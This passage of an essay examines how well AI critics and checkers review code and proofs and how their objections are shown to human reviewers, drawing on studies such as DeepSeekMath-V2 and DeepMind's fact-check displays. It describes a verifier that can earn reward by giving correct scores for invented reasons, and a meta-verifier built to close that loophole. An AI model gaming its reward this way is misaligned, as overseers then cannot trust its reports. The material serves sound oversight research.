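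*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* filters a critic's objections by running the original program and the critic's fixed version on tests and additional inputs. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter drops the objection. When Farrag tried this filter on newer models, it reversed 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labeled correct. In 39 cases the two programs behaved identically, and in the other 23 the fix failed where the original worked. The filter also dropped 11 correct rejections in nearly 2,700 reviews of flawed programs.

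The filter may be better than 62 out of 195 suggests. In 82 of the rejections it kept, the fix gave a different output from the original on some input. Farrag checked these inputs against the written requirements, which supported the fix in 57 cases. In those cases the original program was defective, so the filter was right to keep the critic's objection.

Showing the critic test results before its verdict helped less. Farrag gave the models the results of running the examples in each task's requirements. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points, but with corrected labels they fell by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Those examples test the program in general and may have nothing to do with the critic's objection.

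A model's approval of a bug report is much weaker evidence than a working test. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model acting as a checker accepted 4,125 bug reports, but tests that ran the real code reproduced only 1,824 bugs. Some of the remaining reports may describe real bugs that are hard to trigger.

Someone has to decide what a program should do before a test can check whether it does. If a critic wrongly believes that a function must reject empty lists, it may write a test that correct code will fail. Tests also cannot confirm that a variable name is confusing or that a summary leaves out something important.

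### Training models to check objections

Ordinary mathematical proofs can't be run like programs, so the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model to check objections to them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a critic, which they call a verifier. It describes the problems in a proof and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. During training, the verifier earned more reward the closer its score $s'$ was to an expert's score $s$:

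$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This leaves a loophole. If a flawed proof deserves a 0, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving it a 0 for an invented reason. To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to rate the verifier's analyses and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict these ratings. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

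$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required format and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the reasons a 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This suggests a real improvement rather than a more cautious verifier. But the meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The ratings would therefore miss any invented problem that the meta-verifier also mistook for a real one. Expert ratings of new analyses would be better evidence.

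Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They used such checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof several times. A meta-verifier then checked each reported problem several times, and the problem counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof counted as correct if no reported problem was confirmed. This automatic labeling replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

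Later projects have built on this idea. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the model that checks a verifier's objections compares each one with an expert's notes on the proof's real errors, and its judgment helps determine the verifier's reward. This makes training depend less on the checking model's own mathematical ability, but it may penalize a verifier for reporting a real error that the expert missed. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the method to images. A separate model judges whether the problem the verifier describes in an image is real.

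### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the critic

Running a filter a second time may barely improve precision, because the filter can't remove false alarms that rest on an error it also makes. In the earlier example, the filter kept 36 real objections and 18 of the 60 false ones. Suppose that 15 of the 60 rest on such an error. The filter keeps all 15, along with 3 of the other 45. A second run would leave about 32 real and 15 false objections, so precision would rise only from 67% to 68%. If the filter's mistakes on the second run were independent of those on the first, only about 5 false objections would remain, and precision would be 86%.

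The shared misconceptions account for a quarter of the false alarms before filtering and five-sixths afterwards, so most of the false alarms that reach the reviewer are ones that two models got wrong. Reviewers may also find these harder to reject, especially if the critic's higher precision has led them to check less.

Many critics are closely related to the models that check them, so both may make the same mistakes. CriticGPT and its reward model started from the same trained model. Saunders and colleagues used a single model to write summaries, critique them and estimate how helpful the critiques were. In one of their examples, the model estimated the helpfulness of a critique at 0.886, but a person marked it unhelpful. The critique said that a story did not mention something in the summary. Voting has the same weakness, because a model that misunderstands a library will probably misunderstand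 it in every review.

Song's experiment contains a likely example of such a misconception. A keyword search classified 187 of the 1,995 false findings by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as the result of gaps or biases in what the models had learned. In 136 of these, the model claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the work did not exist. A filter trained on equally old data would probably fail to remove these findings. Letting it look up current documentation would help more than asking it to think again.

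Even a separate check can pass false findings. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), which compares programs with their written specifications, a model judged 15 sampled findings to be genuine. Most of the human experts agreed with the model on 11 of these and disagreed on three, and the experts split evenly on one. Across all 22 findings on which the experts reached a majority, the model agreed with the majority on 15, only modestly better than chance.

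An auditor can look for shared mistakes by asking people to judge a sample of the objections that passed the filter, without showing them the filter's reasons. These judges should run the code where possible and otherwise consult documentation. The false objections they find would make good seeded test items, because human reviewers have to catch such objections without the filter's help.

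## Showing objections to reviewers

Some false objections will get through any filter, so how a company presents them to reviewers also matters. Many changes to the display affect how often people agree with the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In experiments at Google DeepMind, however, raters were more accurate when they saw the AI's evidence without its conclusions, though this benefit disappeared once they had more practice.

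### Ten ways to show a fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested different displays of their fact-checking assistant on sentences it was unsure about. They had the AI check each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of properly formatted results that agreed with the majority verdict. Confidence was 62% or less for 280 sentences, and the AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Unaided people did better than the AI on these sentences, so a company would want people to rate them.

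One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups each saw a different display. The groups averaged 72 people, recruited online, and nobody belonged to more than one. The displays combined search results, quotations the AI had picked as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. One display contained two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

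| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no significant change | 84% | significantly lower |
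| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

A caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row.

Selected evidence was the only display that significantly improved raters' accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and didn't measurably lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but misled them when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was wrong, though not significantly.

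The two opposed fact-checks neither helped nor harmed. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them because this display had twice as much text as the next longest. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence against showing reviewers a defence of the work alongside an objection, especially if both are short.

In all of these experiments, Jain and colleagues combined false alarms with cases in which the AI wrongly called a sentence accurate, so they did not measure the effect of false alarms alone. The drop to about 45% could come mostly from raters who approved false sentences because the AI had approved them. Splitting the existing ratings by type of mistake would show whether it did.

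The figures may also understate the risk of showing evidence to reviewers. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were accurate and useful. A critic that selects misleading quotations might do more harm.

All the displays made raters slower than working alone, and search results without selected evidence took the longest. Paying for accuracy did not stop over-reliance. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

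In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A display that helps new reviewers may be useless or harmful a few months later, so a company should repeat its tests as its reviewers improve.

Ratings were most accurate when the AI rated the sentences it was sure of and people with selected evidence rated the rest. This method got 91.3% of the ratings right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. These figures use the majority vote of several raters. People from earlier experiments could take part again in the round with evidence, so practice may account for some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

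### Agreeing more often and judging better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw AI advice in one of four forms. The advice was right 75% of the time. The form changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Between the first and last forms, for each extra percentage point of agreement with right advice, participants rejected wrong advice 0.88 points less often. The figure would have been 1 if they had just agreed more often with all advice, right or wrong.

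Whether more agreement is good depends on the critic's precision. Suppose reviewers accept a share $a$ of the real objections and reject a share $r$ of the false ones. If $p$ is the critic's precision, the share of objections they judge correctly is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

If a display makes reviewers accept both correct and false objections more often by $t$, the share of objections they judge correctly changes by $t(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the critic's precision. When $t$ is 10 percentage points, that share rises by 5 points at a precision of 75% and falls by 4 points at a precision of 30%. Reviewers are no better at telling correct objections from false ones in either case, so a company that measures only overall accuracy could mistake a more persuasive display for a more informative one.

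In the DeepMind experiments, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict increased their agreement with it by about 15 points when it was right and by 16 or 17 points when it was wrong, so it did not make them better at telling the two apart. Showing them selected evidence increased agreement by 8 points when the AI was right and reduced it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, although the 2.5-point drop could be due to chance.

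A company can use the same figures to estimate when to show verdicts. If raters responded in the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, showing them its reasoning and verdict would be better than giving them no help once the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, and better than showing evidence alone above about 74%. These thresholds are rough because they come from one set of hard sentences, and people who learn that an AI is usually right may check it less.

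*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a case where AI recommendations helped reviewers. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An AI recommended whether to find each legal requirement met, and it was more accurate on every one than unassisted reviewers. Reviewers who saw the recommendations caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than the mistakes they accepted reduced it. Hiding the AI's conclusions to prevent over-reliance might have made these reviewers less accurate.

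### Two answers or many small questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two other displays in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used 191 questions covering general knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception, all of which the model GPT-5-mini had answered with low confidence. One display showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

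On the 122 questions kept for testing, the display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model was right, but by an insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so the display did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the stricter definition because, on average, people did no worse with the wrong answers than without them.

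Participants tended to settle on the first suggested answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Some also used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. If reviewers treat a list of objections the same way, the first will get most of their attention, so the critic should lead with the objection most worth checking. Reviewers may then ignore true objections further down.

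In the other condition, the model divided each question into an average of about nine parts and answered them. People answered the parts where the model's confidence was low, roughly a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The benefit of this method did not depend on whether the model's original answer was right. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers, so the reason for the difference between the conditions is unclear.

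Dividing the questions raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that needed a web search, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each of these changes is based on at most about 30 questions. Detection of deception did not improve. In one type of failure, the model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and did not check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

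A code critic could make the same mistake by giving the reviewer sensible but narrow questions about loops and error handling, and none about whether the program does what the customer wanted. Narrow questions are useful for checking an objection, but someone still has to read the work as a whole.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgment

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two code changes with an AI's help. For one, the AI summarized the change and pointed out possible problems before they started. For the other, it only answered their questions.

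In the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues, developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, particularly for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. One worried about concentrating on the AI's suggestions and missing something else, which fits the narrower attention in the Tufano experiment. That developer suggested reviewing the code first and then asking the AI whether there were further issues. The study did not measure accuracy or speed, so it doesn't show which order works better.

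Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. But a first decision can be hard to give up, as it may have been for the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues, so people may stick to it even when the advice is right. Having reviewers judge the work before they see the objections could therefore protect good work from false objections but also make reviewers ignore some true ones.

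How much time reviewers lose by reading the program before the objections depends on what they would otherwise do. A reviewer who intends to read the whole program anyway loses little, but one who would have gone straight to five suspicious lines now has to read hundreds.

A reasonable compromise is to show reviewers a neutral summary, let them list the faults they find, then show them the objections, and only then ask for an overall rating. Reviewers still get help with unfamiliar code, and adding a fault to an unfinished list may be easier than revising a score they have already given. Nobody has tested this combination, but a company could use seeded items to compare it with showing objections at the start.

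### Confidence scores and graded alarms

In the DeepMind experiments, confidence scores did not give raters enough help in deciding which AI verdicts to doubt. Raters who saw only the verdict and its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the scores were fairly accurate and all of the sentences in this analysis had low ones. Adding scores to the full display did not prevent over-reliance either, and tended to make raters slower.

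Confidence scores may still be useful in some cases. Raters saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, so they couldn't compare doubtful verdicts with clearly confident ones. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of house-price estimates in which showing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust. But *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that misaligned confidence signals led to worse sorting of security alerts than the baseline display did, mainly by amplifying overconfidence. Before showing scores to reviewers, a company should therefore check how often objections with a given score are right.

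Graded alarms are simpler than percentages. They use different signals for different chances that something is wrong, so researchers call them likelihood alarms. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them on people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to their mental load. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that alarms with three levels can reduce the performance problems that on-off alarms cause.

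Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, of which 38 are real, and a reviewer has time to check 30. If the objections all look alike and the reviewer picks at random, about 11 of those 30 will be real. Now suppose the critic labels 30 of the objections "likely", of which 80% are real, and the other 70 "possible", of which 20% are real. A reviewer who checks only the likely ones finds 24 real faults in the same time.

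This reviewer also ignores the 14 real faults among the 70 objections labeled "possible". If nobody reads those objections, grading has the same effect as a stricter cutoff, except that the company may believe someone has checked them. The company could ask reviewers to check a few "possible" objections at random each week to see whether they still deserve low priority.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined graded alarms with a known remedy for the cry-wolf effect, which is to give people extra information for checking the alarms. They also varied how much effort checking took. For a code reviewer, this information could be the output of a test or a quotation from the documentation. The grade helps the reviewer choose which objection to check, and the test output makes checking faster.

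### Severity, length and placement

Reviewers need to know how much an objection matters as well as how likely it is to be true. Some developers in the WirelessCar study struggled to tell important findings from minor ones, especially in long summaries. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 15% of the developers who answered questions about using AI for review used it to rank the comments it generated.

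Critics often judge severity badly, as they did in Song's experiment, so a bright red label on a false objection could take reviewers' time away from a real one with a less alarming label. Describing the consequence, for example "a customer could be charged twice", is safer because reviewers can check whether it would really happen, though a sentence takes longer to read than a coloured label.

Length is a more common complaint than inaccuracy. Newman and colleagues found that 53% of developers saw AI comments that were too long or complex at least half the time, and 39% saw too many comments that often. One developer cannot tolerate scrolling through 15 comments, so he has an AI present its comments one at a time. This makes it harder to notice when several comments describe the same fault.

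Comments can also be too short. In the same survey, 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Cutting the explanation would make such comments quicker to read but even harder to check. The display should give the claim in a sentence or two and keep the supporting details one click away.

Sun and colleagues examined which AI comments led developers to change their code. Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers acted on 4.2% of those that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were more than half code. They also acted somewhat more often on shorter comments than on longer ones. Developers at WirelessCar likewise asked for brief comments that name the file and line.

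Comments from tools that commented on particular lines were followed by code changes more often than those from tools that reviewed whole files. But the tools also differed in other ways, such as their instructions to the model, so these patterns don't prove that the format made people act. A change in the code also doesn't show that the comment was right. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers may act on code-rich comments because they can easily copy the solution. If so, a false objection that includes code would also be easier to accept.

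Letting developers request a review can reduce unwanted comments. For the most widely used tool that Sun and colleagues studied, developers acted on 12.8% of comments from reviews they had requested, compared with 6.8% from automatic reviews. Developers who requested a review were probably already more interested in the answer. If a company reviewed code only on request, it would miss real faults in changes that developers felt sure about.

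### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

Many AI products carry a notice that the output may contain mistakes. The raters in the DeepMind experiments learned in a tutorial that the assistant could be wrong and saw further warnings next to its output, but they still relied too much on its verdicts. Every group with AI help received warnings, so the experiments can't show whether the warnings helped.

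General warnings can also make people distrust correct information. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) tested a banner above search results about the reputation of sources. The banner lowered people's trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a point on the rating scale but did not change their trust in false results, which was already low. A similar banner above a critic's comments might lead reviewers to discount true objections without catching more false ones.

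A specific figure may work better. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier research in which people who knew an automated aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more appropriately than people who did not. A code critic could display a note such as "12 of the last 40 comments of this type were real faults". People would have to confirm those faults independently, since a count of accepted comments would include any false ones that had convinced reviewers. The company would also have to update the figure as its code improved. A low figure might still lead reviewers to dismiss comments about real faults along with the false alarms.

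### A worked display

The program that was supposed to open only files inside `/safedir` gives a good test of these choices. CriticGPT's comments on it mixed a serious security hole with a trivial remark, an exaggerated one and a spurious one. A display of the serious objection could look like this, with an invented file name and line number:

```
open_file.py, line 5

The task allows no access to anything outside /safedir. The code opens a file if its full path starts with "/safedir". When a test asked for /safedir_private/passwords, the file opened. If this objection is real, users can read files they should not have access to.

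[Real fault]   [Minor]   [Not a fault]   [Can't tell]

[Show details and run the test again]
[Show 3 comments without a test]
```

The reviewer opens this display after reading the program and noting any faults. The file name and line number save them from searching for the problem. The task comes next because a test is useful only if it checks what the customer asked for. If the critic had misunderstood the task, the reviewer could notice it here.

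The reviewer sees the code and the test result instead of a verdict and a confidence score. These correspond to the selected evidence in the DeepMind experiments, although any objection still implies that something is wrong. The reviewer can rerun the test to check that the critic reported it correctly. The computing time to write and run such tests costs money, and if each test takes a minute to repeat, checking 60 objections takes an extra hour.

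The line about consequences replaces a severity label. It gives the reviewer a reason to check this objection before the others, and they can give it lower priority if, say, only trusted administrators will use the program.

None of the four answers is preselected, so the reviewer cannot accept the objection by doing nothing, as Tufano's developers could. "Minor" lets them agree with a true but trivial objection without treating it as serious, and "Can't tell" means they don't have to guess. The proposed fix appears only after they answer, because a ready-made fix might tempt them to accept the objection without checking it. These choices add a click or two to every objection, and some developers may not bother to open a useful fix.

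The same format would make CriticGPT's false objection easy to reject. CriticGPT warned about opening files "without a specific mode", but the "Code" line would have to quote the instruction that opens the file, which specifies read mode. Quoting that instruction might also lead the critic to detect the contradiction and drop the objection.

The three comments without a test are about read-only access, the error messages and symbolic links. Collapsing them spares the reviewer the first two, which are trivial or exaggerated, but also hides the third, which describes a real way around the directory check. For a program meant to protect files, the company should show untested security objections in full, even though some will be false.
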